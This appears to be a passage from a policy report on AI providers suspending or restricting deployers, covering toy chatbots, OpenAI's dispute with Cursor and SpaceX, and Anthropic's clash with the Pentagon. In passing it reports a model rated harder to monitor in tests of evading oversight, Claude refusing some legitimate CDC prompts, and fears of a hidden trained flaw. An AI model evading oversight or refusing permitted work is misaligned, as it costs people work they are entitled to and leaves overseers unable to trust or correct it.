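By late 2026 shops were doing much of the enforcement. Tangermann (2026) reported in *AI-Powered “Safe Roleplay” Plushie for Kids Pulled From Shelves* that Walmart, Target and Macy's agreed to pull a plush cat made by Contixo after NBC News contacted them. NBC had found that the cat described massacres and sexual violence in graphic detail. On 23 November more than 155 organisations and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling chatbot toys for under-16s until independent tests showed they were safe.

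Amazon partly did this within ten days. Giella (2026), in *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*, reported that Amazon had removed toys from at least eight brands, including Alilo, GoLabs, Contixo, Miko and Curio, and now required brands to get approval before selling AI toys there. Most model providers had not introduced this kind of check. Amazon had not explained how the approval would work, and the campaign group Fairplay said a few toys had slipped through.

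Amazon can check the age on a toy's box, which OpenAI never sees. It can't read the toy's conversations, but OpenAI can read many of them. Amazon's rule would also have done nothing about Kumma in 2025, because PIRG bought the bear from FoloToy's own website.

Governments moved more slowly. In March, a letter published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026) urged the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, to seek court orders against deceptive marketing of AI toys. Toy News Online's *Cute Companions or Hidden Hazards?* (2026) reported that California would pause sales of chatbot toys for under-16s from 1 January.

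### Three earlier suspensions

OpenAI had cut off small developers before. The first well-known case was Project December, a website where the game designer Jason Rohrer let people build their own chatbots on GPT-3. In July 2021 the San Francisco Chronicle reported on a man who had used it to talk to a simulation of his dead fiancée, and traffic to the site surged. Rohrer asked OpenAI to raise his usage limit, and the request led OpenAI to look more closely at the site. According to The Register, it told him to add content filters and automated monitoring and to stop users from designing their own bots. He refused, partly because he thought the conversations should stay private, and OpenAI ended his access in early September, about six weeks after the article. He kept the site running on a weaker model with downloadable weights. OpenAI had given Rohrer a warning and a list of conditions before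 cutting him off, but it is not known to have given FoloToy either.

In January 2024 a political committee supporting Dean Phillips, a Democrat running against President Biden for the party's nomination, paid a start-up called Delphi to build a chatbot that answered voters in his voice. The bot told users that it was an AI. OpenAI's rules banned both political campaigning and chatbots that impersonate candidates, and the company had publicised them that same week. After The Washington Post asked about the bot, the committee said it had told Delphi to switch to open models. But on 19 January, four days before the New Hampshire primary, OpenAI suspended Delphi's account, and Delphi took the bot down a few days after its launch. There is no public record of a warning from OpenAI, but the publicised rules gave Delphi good reason to expect a suspension.

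In January 2025, videos spread of a motorised rifle that aimed and fired blanks on spoken commands. Its builder, an engineer known online as STS 3D, ran the commands through OpenAI's voice service. OpenAI told Futurism that it had spotted the breach itself and told the developer to stop before any journalist asked. OpenAI's policies forbade using the service to develop weapons or to automate systems that affect people's physical safety. News reports described this as a cut-off, though OpenAI mentioned only a notice to stop in its statement. Cutting off access would not have disabled the gun's motors, and other speech software could have turned the same commands into movements.

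### Four cases and the ones nobody heard about

OpenAI's speed did not closely match the danger. It took about a day to act against a teddy bear that might mislead a small child and about as long to act against a labelled campaign bot, yet it negotiated with Rohrer for weeks. The clarity of the rule explains more of the difference. OpenAI's rules forbade a campaign bot or a voice-controlled gun whatever it said, so there was little to discuss. The dispute over Project December was about how much supervision an unusual product needed, which takes longer to settle. FoloToy's case looks more like Rohrer's, because OpenAI allowed AI toys in general and objected to how one of them behaved, but OpenAI handled it as if such toys were banned outright.

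All four cases involved publicity. Rohrer asked for a higher limit after a newspaper feature brought him more traffic, and a reporter's questions, a viral video and a consumer report preceded the other three decisions. Landymore observed that OpenAI had acted quickly before when a questionable use of its models went viral. OpenAI said it had found the problem first only in the rifle case, and nobody outside the company can check that claim.

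Outsiders know about these suspensions because they were publicised, so they don't show that OpenAI acts only when embarrassed. It may have quietly suspended hundreds of other developers after its own monitoring flagged them, or sent warnings that worked. A developer who loses access for endangering children has good reason to keep quiet about it. OpenAI told PIRG in March 2026 that it takes action against developers who break its rules, but gave no numbers.

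Products that got bad publicity and kept their access would be better evidence of whether publicity alone leads to a cut-off. PIRG's March report drew attention to more than 20 toys that claimed to use OpenAI's models, and OpenAI announced no new suspensions in its reply. That counts a little against the idea that any bad press brings a cut-off. But the report mostly objected to the toys' existence and did not publish a transcript as damning as Kumma's for each of them, and some may not have been using OpenAI's models.

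OpenAI could largely settle the matter, without naming anyone, by publishing how many deployers it suspends each year, which rule each one broke, whether each received a warning, and whether the first report came from monitoring or from outside the company.

The known cases also involve only developers that OpenAI could easily do without: a lone game designer, a start-up, a hobbyist and a toymaker. We can't tell from them whether OpenAI would treat Mattel the same way if a Barbie doll talked like Kumma. OpenAI's dispute with Cursor, a coding tool with a far larger business, is a better guide to how it treats large customers.

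## OpenAI and Cursor: a cut-off for expected breaches, later reversed

FoloToy lost access to OpenAI's models within a day of a critical report. OpenAI gave Cursor 76 days' notice, a published explanation and eventually a new contract. Cursor, the deployer in this case, is a coding tool that SpaceX bought for $60 billion in August 2026. Its end users are software developers, who pick a model from Cursor's menu and have it write, review and debug their code.

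OpenAI gave notice because it expected Cursor's new owner, SpaceX, to break its rules. It did not accuse Cursor of having broken any. But SpaceX also sold a rival family of models, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, had just lost a lawsuit against OpenAI, so OpenAI had other possible reasons to drop Cursor.

### From purchase to notice

SpaceX absorbed xAI, the maker of the Grok models, in February 2026 and agreed to buy Cursor in June. In July, before the purchase was complete, SpaceX's AI division released Grok 4.5. Engadget's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* quotes Cursor's announcement that it had worked with SpaceX to train the model, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Cursor offered the model on all plans. Cursor was now selling access to OpenAI's models while helping to build a competing one.

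The purchase closed on 14 August, according to *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026). On 28 August, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to end the contract and proposed a shutoff date of 12 November. Cursor could keep the OpenAI models it already had until then, but OpenAI immediately stopped giving it new ones, including Astra, which it released to other customers six days after giving notice.

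### The change-of-control clause

A change-of-control clause lets one party end a contract if someone new takes control of the other. A provider that has vetted a customer's managers and accepted their promises may not want to be bound to whoever buys the company.

OpenAI wrote in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that its custom agreement gave it a limited time to cancel after such a change, and that it had chosen the latest date it could. The agreement is not public, but 12 November was exactly 90 days after the sale closed, which suggests that OpenAI had 90 days to cancel. If so, it could have given developers two more weeks by sending the notice on the day the sale closed.

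The time limit may also explain why OpenAI acted before anyone had broken the contract. OpenAI's standard 2025 agreement did not let it terminate for convenience. If Cursor's contract had the same restriction, OpenAI had to choose by November between leaving without evidence against SpaceX and staying until it had some. OpenAI feared misuse on SpaceX's own computers, so it might never have found that evidence.

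A clause like this is fairer to a deployer than a surprise suspension because the deployer knows about it from the start. SpaceX could have asked to read the contract before it agreed to pay $60 billion, but the developers who used Cursor had no chance to read it.

The drawback is that the provider may not need any reason beyond the sale, so it can use the clause against a competitor as well as a careless owner. A start-up whose suppliers all have such clauses also becomes less valuable to any buyer that competes with them. European rules on switching cloud provider would not have helped Cursor. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* that they protect customers who want to leave, not customers whose provider drops them.

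### OpenAI's grounds

OpenAI gave three grounds for its decision:

- Twitter, which now belongs to SpaceX, had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk acquired it.
- Musk had admitted under oath earlier in 2026 that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service.
- As models became more capable, OpenAI had greater accountability for making sure that customers used Astra within its terms.

The complaint about Twitter is the weakest of these. OpenAI linked to a newspaper article from April 2023 but did not explain what the contract covered or how Twitter had broken it. A company that breaks one kind of agreement will not necessarily misuse an AI model.

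The admission about xAI is much better evidence, because it concerns the kind of breach OpenAI feared. According to the market research firm IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), Musk acknowledged that xAI had used OpenAI's outputs to train Grok. Few providers will have a sworn admission from the head of the company they are worried about. OpenAI also said that xAI's own terms were similar, so xAI could hardly call the rule unreasonable.

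OpenAI's concern about Astra had some basis too. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that the model was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight, and that OpenAI considered this a serious decline. A coding tool lets a model change files and run programs, so a provider has good reason to care who operates the tool. But OpenAI did not say what it thought SpaceX might do with Astra that another customer would not.

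None of the three grounds involves an alleged breach by Cursor. IDC noted that nobody had accused Cursor of misusing OpenAI's models, and OpenAI praised the Cursor team, its partner for nearly four years. The same people still ran the product but now worked for Musk.

### Training on a provider's outputs

Distillation is training one model on another model's answers. The new model can acquire some of the original's abilities even though its maker never sees the original's weights or training data.

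Suppose a developer asks an OpenAI model to fix a crash in a payroll program. The model reads the files, tries a repair, runs the tests, and tries again when one fails. Another model could learn from a record of those steps. IDC pointed out that Cursor generates a large and concentrated stream of these records, covering debugging, code review and software tool use, and that they would be especially valuable if they came from a new model like Astra.

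Providers have a commercial reason to forbid this, since a rival that copies the results avoids much of the cost of producing them. There is also a safety argument, because a copy might acquire the original's skill at breaking into computers without its tendency to refuse to do so, and the original provider could not switch the copy off. OpenAI did not make this argument in its notice, although it linked Astra's name to a page about critical cyber capabilities.

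Distillation breaches the contractual envelope without making the deployer's product more dangerous. The developer with the payroll program gets the same repair whether or not SpaceX later uses that repair to train Grok. In the dispute over FoloToy's bear, by contrast, the user was the person at risk.

Cutting off Cursor would also have been only a partial fix. xAI had trained on OpenAI's outputs before SpaceX bought Cursor, so it evidently had another way to get them.

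### Cursor's reply

Musk replied that he "couldn't care less", according to Shah and Kalia's *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor*. But Michael Truell, a Cursor co-founder who had become a SpaceX executive, said the company was talking to OpenAI about a solution.

Truell also said that OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of Cursor's user traffic. Many people on social media did not believe him, and outsiders had no way to check. He had reason to play down the loss, since worried customers might leave. Even if the figure was right, traffic is a poor measure of how much users depend on a model. A developer might use a cheap model for hundreds of small completions a day and save OpenAI's for a bug that other models can't fix.

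Truell said that Cursor had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure". AWS could plausibly claim to be neutral towards Parler because Amazon did not run a competing social network, but OpenAI sells a coding agent, Codex, that competes with Cursor. IDC argued that the withdrawal would strengthen Codex by removing a leading alternative for people who want to use OpenAI's models. The two sides' leaders, Musk and Sam Altman, were also personal enemies. Musk had sued OpenAI and Altman, its chief executive, for $150 billion, and a jury had rejected the case that spring because he filed it too late.

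### What 76 days made possible

Withholding Astra while still supplying older models suited the risk OpenAI described. If SpaceX wanted to train Grok on the older models' answers, it could already have done so, and another 76 days of access would have added fairly little. Astra's answers would have been far more useful to copy, and OpenAI could withhold Astra without taking away anything developers were already using.

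Developers also had time to prepare. On a help page, OpenAI listed three ways for them to keep using its models inside Cursor: paying OpenAI directly and entering their own API key, installing the Codex extension, or going through a cloud service such as Amazon's or Microsoft's.

These were only partial replacements. A developer's own key would not work with Cursor's autocomplete, automatic model selection, cloud agents, automations or command-line tool. A developer who had built an overnight job on one of those features would have had to rebuild it with another company's model. With 76 days' notice, they could do that in advance. After an immediate cut-off, they might not have learned of the problem until the job failed.

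The notice also left both companies with something to negotiate over, because Cursor could still get Astra and OpenAI could still withdraw the older models. SpaceX had good reason to want Astra, since even SpaceX did not claim in July that Grok 4.5 beat its competitors' largest and latest models, as Axios reported. If OpenAI had cut Cursor off overnight, Cursor could have moved its users to Claude, Gemini or Grok, and OpenAI would have had less to bargain with.

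Mobileye had tried something similar with Tesla, but it could not switch off the chips in cars already on the road. OpenAI was in a stronger position because it could stop serving its older models at any time, subject to the contract.

Eleven weeks' notice was reasonable for Cursor because the harm that OpenAI feared would fall mainly on OpenAI, which could decide how much of that risk to accept. A provider isn't free to make that choice when the risk falls on a child, so the same notice would have been indefensible for Kumma.

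Long notice can also encourage the misuse a provider is worried about. A customer that expects to lose a model in November has a motive to collect as many of the model's answers as possible before then. There is no public evidence that SpaceX did this, but OpenAI would have struggled to distinguish it from heavy ordinary use of Cursor that autumn.

Cursor's size explains part of the contrast with FoloToy. OpenAI says it typically writes custom contracts for large partners, and Cursor's contract set out how much notice OpenAI could give. The greater danger in FoloToy's case justifies a faster suspension, but not OpenAI's public silence about what the toymaker had to fix.

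### The December agreement

OpenAI temporarily extended Cursor's access to the models past 12 November, and on 2 December the companies announced a new agreement. By then, SpaceX had renamed the product Grok Build.

The agreement gives Cursor access to the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. OpenAI told Reuters that the agreement included stronger protections on the use of its models and their outputs, and that the company was also improving its own safeguards (carried by Dunya News as *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*, 2026). Neither company has disclosed the financial terms, whether OpenAI may inspect SpaceX's systems, how long the agreement lasts or what would happen after a breach.

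OpenAI complained in August that it could not rely on SpaceX to keep its contracts. More promises in the contract don't solve that problem unless OpenAI can check whether SpaceX keeps them. Constantin reported that OpenAI credited "important technical progress" by the two teams, so the agreement may include controls that don't depend on SpaceX's word. For instance, Cursor might store OpenAI's answers where the people who train Grok cannot reach them, with logs that OpenAI can examine. If the agreement has no such controls, then either OpenAI accepted in December a risk it had refused in August, or it had exaggerated the risk in the first place.

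### Safety, contract or competition

Outsiders can't observe OpenAI's motives, but they can compare what it did with what each motive would predict.

OpenAI was willing to let developers use its models inside Cursor with their own keys, so it probably didn't think the product was dangerous to them. The offer is consistent with a concern about accountability, because each developer would have a direct contract with OpenAI, which IDC thought could make misuse easier to trace and punish. It is also consistent with a commercial motive, because OpenAI would be paid its standard prices and deal directly with Cursor's customers.

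OpenAI's treatment of other competitors somewhat supports its explanation. OpenAI pointed developers to Amazon and Microsoft, which also build their own models, so having a competing model evidently didn't disqualify a company by itself. Musk's admission about xAI gave OpenAI a specific reason to treat SpaceX differently.

The settlement is evidence against the theory that OpenAI mainly wanted to help Codex, because it would then be odd to give Codex's competitor its strongest models three months later. But OpenAI may have decided that developers would stay with Cursor anyway, or SpaceX may have paid much more under the new agreement. The undisclosed price matters for the same reason as the price increase that Tesla accused Mobileye of demanding. A provider probably wasn't very worried about safety if it drops its objection in exchange for money, but its stated concern may have been sincere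 if it gets controls on outputs instead.

OpenAI could have made this much easier to judge by publishing its conditions in August. If it had said it would continue supplying Cursor once SpaceX accepted particular limits on storing and reusing outputs, anyone could have compared those conditions with the December terms. OpenAI would also have had to explain any later change to those conditions.

OpenAI's fear of distillation was probably genuine, since xAI had admittedly done it before and OpenAI withheld the model whose outputs were most worth copying. But OpenAI largely feared losing a commercial advantage, while it described the issue mainly as a matter of trust and contract compliance. A provider is entitled to protect its business this way, but it should not expect the same deference it would get for cutting off a product that endangers people.

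### Windsurf and bans based on ownership

Anthropic had faced a similar choice in June 2025, when it emerged that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf, another coding tool. Anthropic restricted Windsurf's access to Claude, but the purchase then fell through. OpenAI waited until SpaceX had completed its purchase of Cursor. Waiting is fairer to the deployer, which doesn't lose access over a sale that never happens, but the provider may have to supply a future competitor for several months.

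Hours after OpenAI announced its decision, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown said the company would increase the computing power it devoted to Claude in Cursor. OpenAI and SpaceX both make models that compete with Claude, so a general rule against supplying competitors' coding tools cannot explain why Anthropic restricted one and supported the other.

IDC suggested that Anthropic wanted to protect its access to the computing power that Axios had reported it was leasing from SpaceX. This is plausible, because Anthropic would have been cutting off a product owned by one of its suppliers, but it is an inference from the business relationship. Brown's explanation was that Cursor had been a trusted partner for years, and Anthropic may have had contractual protections that outsiders do not know about.

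A provider could be more consistent by publishing an ownership rule in advance. It might refuse any customer that is majority-owned by a competing model developer, or by companies from a country it does not supply. IDC noted that concern about distillation first spread because of allegations that Chinese developers had trained on the outputs of American models. A provider might respond by refusing all Chinese-owned customers.

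Such a rule is predictable and saves the provider from guessing how a particular owner will behave, but it is very crude. It would exclude a Chinese-owned hotel in Lisbon that wants a model to answer questions about breakfast, yet allow a customer in which a competing developer holds 49%. A competing developer could also get around it by buying access through an intermediary or, as xAI showed, by obtaining outputs without owning a coding tool.

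Providers could instead write change-of-control clauses that start with a review. The new owner would have a fixed period, perhaps 60 days, to explain how it will handle the model's outputs and to accept checks on them. The provider would withhold newer models in the meantime and end the contract only if the owner refused. OpenAI and SpaceX reached a broadly similar result, but only after OpenAI had told every developer using its models in Cursor to prepare for a shutoff that did not happen.

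## Anthropic and the Pentagon: when the customer rejects the limits

SpaceX accepted stricter terms to get OpenAI's models. By contrast, the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, told Anthropic in early 2026 to drop the last two limits on how the military could use Claude. When Anthropic refused, the department ordered Claude out of its systems and declared the company a risk to national security.

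Anthropic was the provider and the department was the deployer, usually with a cloud company or defence contractor between them. The end users were officers, analysts and civilian staff. The people with the most to lose from misuse were outsiders whom the military might watch or attack.

### Two bans that Anthropic could not enforce

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security work, in March 2025, and that July it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California, who heard one of the two lawsuits that followed, recorded this history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She noted that the Pentagon had vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret clearance, and had identified no supply-chain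 risk from the company before March 2026.

Anthropic's usage policy for military customers was looser than its commercial one. By January 2026, the military policy allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But it had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and kill targets without a human decision.

Both bans existed only in the contract. Once Claude Gov is running on the department's systems, Anthropic cannot see the prompts, change the model or shut it down. A monitor scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic never receives the scores. To change how Claude behaves, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the department tests before deciding whether to install it. Anthropic was in much the same position as Mobileye was with the chips it had already sold. If the military had broken either ban, Anthropic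 might well have learned of it from news reports.

### What "any lawful use" means

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Defense Department discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a department AI platform. The department wanted Anthropic to replace all its usage restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

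Such a clause extends the contractual envelope to every lawful use but does not change the tested envelope. Suppose the law lets a drone choose its own targets on a battlefield that civilians have left, and a provider's tests show that its model mistakes one ambulance in fifty for a troop carrier. The provider can warn the customer but can't cut it off for breach of contract. The provider could still object to illegal uses, but the department's lawyers would decide first what was legal, and a provider in Anthropic's position could not see how the model was being used anyway.

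Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft wording with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, from 4 December to 4 March.

### Ten days to a removal order

Amodei met Hegseth on 24 February. According to an Anthropic executive, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said he had many other suppliers who "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from government work. Alternatively, he might treat Claude as indispensable rather than dangerous and use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies, to make Anthropic provide it without the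 limits.

On 26 February Amodei said that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave agencies such as the department six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain designation online. He also barred every company that did business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic" and said Anthropic would keep serving the department for up to six months.

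The paperwork came afterwards. Michael set out the alleged risk in a four-page memo on 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, relying on two laws. Anthropic received the letter on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." No deal followed, and on 5 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

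### Anthropic's case

Anthropic's first argument was that language models can misjudge a situation or act in ways their makers did not intend, and that the danger grows when nobody is supervising them. A mistake by a model that controls a weapon, unlike a mistake in a report, may leave no time for someone to correct it. Amodei told Michael that the proposed limits came from knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that Anthropic was not second-guessing how the department ran its operations. In the terms used for other deployers, Anthropic had written a contractual limit at the edge of its tested envelope.

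The argument about surveillance was partly about reliability too, since Anthropic thought Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, but it was mostly about rights. Amodei wrote that AI changes what surveillance can do "in ways that existing law was not written to address". An analyst who reads one stranger's public posts does little harm, but a model could read everybody's posts and combine them with other records into a file on every citizen. Each step might be legal because legislators never imagined anyone doing all of them at once, so a promise to obey the law gives people less protection here than it does where the law anticipated the technology.

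Anthropic could also argue that it was asking for little. It had proposed fixed rules that the department would know before signing, and it said it had never objected to a particular military operation. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if it found the rules unacceptable.

Anthropic's ban on autonomous weapons has stronger support than its ban on mass surveillance. Anthropic knows more than almost anyone about how Claude fails, so its judgment about autonomous weapons deserves a lot of weight. It has no comparable expertise in how far a democracy may watch its citizens. Its objection to mass surveillance is moral and political, and would remain even if Claude never made a mistake. A company may refuse to sell a product on such grounds, but it can't expect elected officials to treat its opinion as a technical finding.

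### The department's case

The department argued that elected officials should control the military. Voters choose the president, and Congress passes the laws on war and surveillance, but nobody elected Anthropic's managers. If one supplier can forbid two lawful uses, another could forbid ten, or refuse to support a war its staff dislike. Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people would decide the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Cloudflare's leaders had raised a similar doubt about their own legitimacy.

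The department also objected to depending on Anthropic, because a commander who plans an operation around a tool needs to know that it will work. Michael said that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception to a ban. Anthropic may have meant to offer flexibility, but an officer under fire would have to wait for a software company to approve the next move. Michael also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, though Amodei later told the department that the company had no objection to that use.

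The best evidence for this concern came from a civilian agency. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to solve the problem, and nobody suggested that the company had meant any harm. But the incident shows that a provider's safeguards can unintentionally obstruct legitimate government work.

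Some outsiders accepted part of this case. Lawfare, a publication on national-security law, argued that Claude raised concerns about vendor reliability from the government's perspective, but that the designation went beyond the law. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defended the department. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objected to one that "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology".

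But the department's original account of the danger was wrong. Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of a military operation, and he repeated this in a sworn declaration on 17 March. Anthropic gave evidence that it had no such access, and the government offered nothing to rebut it. In his next declaration, a week later, Michael discussed only the risk from model updates. By the summer, the government had conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

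The government's remaining fear was that Anthropic might secretly train a flaw into a future version. Testing before installation would probably catch a model that often refused orders, but it could miss one that misbehaved only in some rare situation. The government's lawyers told Lin that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department cannot check them as it would check hardware. That worry is reasonable for every AI supplier, including those that accept "any lawful use", so the sensible precaution is to keep a second company's model ready.

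### Lin's ruling: punishment for speech

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for speech protected by the First Amendment. To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government then had to show that it would have acted the same way without that speech.

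Lin thought the limits themselves could not explain the punishment, because they had been in force for two years while officials praised Claude and approved it for sensitive work. Nobody in the government had recorded a supply-chain concern until the dispute was in the news. Hegseth then accused Anthropic of "arrogance" in his announcement, and Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown partly because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". His friendly email two days later was hard to reconcile with a sincere belief that Anthropic might sabotage the military.

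The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused silently. Lin did not believe this. She thought the government had been privately pursuing a contract while publicly making an example of the company.

She also found that the government had violated due process by labeling an American company an adversary without first explaining why or letting it respond. If the department had asked, Anthropic could have corrected the mistake about remote access before anyone acted on it.

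The first of the two laws Hegseth had used, a 2010 statute, covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a national-security system. Lin read it as a law about covert attacks and thought it didn't apply to a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. Hegseth had also skipped required steps. He had to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered, but his letters mentioned none. The department's rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time.

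The government did not defend the ban on contractors doing unrelated business with Anthropic, and conceded that no statute supported it. But Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had violated the separation of powers, and left the department free to choose another supplier and to end its contracts by lawful means.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling: motive does not matter

Hegseth made his second designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld it on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined it, and Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

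The majority's reasoning depended on two verbs in the statute's definition of a supply-chain risk. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), published by CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, quotes the key passages. The definition includes acts that "manipulate" a system's design so as to "deny" its use. The majority took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow". The court asked "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", so on this reading a supplier's act can meet the definition without bad intent.

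Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog summary of the opinion, reports that the majority found "ample support" for the department's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a risk. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), a Reuters report, says the majority also rejected the claim of retaliation. Katsas took seriously the possibility that "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" could cause operations to fail. That concern does not strictly contradict the evidence that Anthropic has no off switch, because a model trained to refuse certain tasks can stop working without anyone switching it off.

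Henderson thought Congress had written the law to stop "nefarious actors" who use deception. She warned that, on the majority's reading, a contractor willing and able to enforce restrictions the department finds unreasonable poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) similarly criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

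Henderson's reading suits the text better than the majority's. "Manipulate" appears in a list alongside sabotage and maliciously introducing unwanted functions, which suggests that Congress meant something underhand. The majority's definition could also cover a great deal of ordinary commercial software, since licences routinely restrict what customers may do. The majority did have a good practical point. A supplier's principles can cause a military operation to fail even when they are sincere, so a law meant to protect military systems could reasonably ignore the supplier's reasons.

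### Why both rulings can stand

Anthropic had to challenge each designation in a different court. Hickey (2026) explained in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* that a company excluded under the 2018 law has 60 days to ask the D.C. Circuit to review the decision. Anthropic had to challenge the rest in an ordinary trial court, so it filed two cases on 9 March. Neither court reviews the other's decisions.

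The courts' orders do not conflict in practice. The department may keep Claude out of its information systems, including those its contractors build or run. It cannot enforce the designation under the 2010 law or punish contractors for unrelated dealings with Anthropic. The civilian agencies that cut off Claude on Trump's orders had no lawful basis to do so. A shipbuilder could keep using Claude in its marketing department but might have to remove it from software for the navy.

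Many contractors may ignore the distinction. After the D.C. ruling, lawyers quoted in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* suggested that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. If enough contractors stop, the ruling will have much of the commercial effect of the boycott that Lin struck down.

The courts did disagree, however, on how the First Amendment applied to the same events. Lin considered the social-media announcements, the ban on contractors and the designation together, and the insults in those announcements were strong evidence of motive. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion under the 2018 law and deferred more to the department's judgment on national security. The same three judges had refused in April to suspend that designation. In an order quoted by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic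 PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military procurement during a war.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility. Leon Panetta, a former CIA director and defence secretary, was among those who later filed supporting briefs, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

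The court had not announced a decision on the petition by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch, which is some evidence for his prediction but a small sample. The government may also challenge Lin's ruling. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported in August that an appeal was likely, and an earlier appeal against her temporary order of 26 March was on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

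### OpenAI's deal

OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon hours after the government punished Anthropic, according to Huamani's Associated Press article *Judge* (2026). Hegseth's January order covered every AI contract, so OpenAI presumably had to accept "any lawful use".

The Information published what it described as a memo from Amodei to Anthropic's staff, which mentioned a "safety layer" that was reportedly also part of OpenAI's agreement with the department. Amodei dismissed it as "safety theater", but he was hardly impartial, since OpenAI is Anthropic's main rival and had just won work from a customer that Anthropic was losing.

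A safety layer could still be an alternative to a contractual ban, because it would build the limit into the software, where it would work even if the provider couldn't see what the customer was doing. But a layer that could block a lawful order is the kind of constraint the department called dangerous in Claude. A layer without that power might still record how officers use the model, which would help an inspector general or a court afterwards but would not stop a bad use in progress.

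Other customers also found substitutes. One Anthropic partner moved its Food and Drug Administration work to a competing model. Hegseth had told Anthropic that many other suppliers had never raised the same concerns. If that was true, Anthropic's refusal kept Claude out of two kinds of work without making it much harder for the Pentagon to do that work with another model.

### What the refusal cost

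The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years. Anthropic told Lin that the full set of penalties could cost it several billion dollars in 2026 alone, including half or more of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients. The potential loss was therefore at least ten times the value of the agreement. More than 100 business customers asked Anthropic whether it was still safe to work with.

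Most of those losses were forecasts. Lin's order of 26 March suspended the broadest penalties after about four weeks, and the government pointed to news reports that Anthropic's revenue was still growing in the spring. Lin gave these reports little weight because her order had limited the damage. It is also unclear how much military business Anthropic lost directly. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse states that the department cancelled Anthropic's contracts, but the government argued before Lin that the company's federal contracts had not yet been terminated.

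Anthropic also had a product the government wanted. In April it announced Mythos, a model with strong cybersecurity skills, and Amodei talked with senior White House officials about working together on it. According to news reports that Lin cited, the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun deploying it. A smaller provider without such a model would have had less to bargain with, and might not have survived long enough to win in court.

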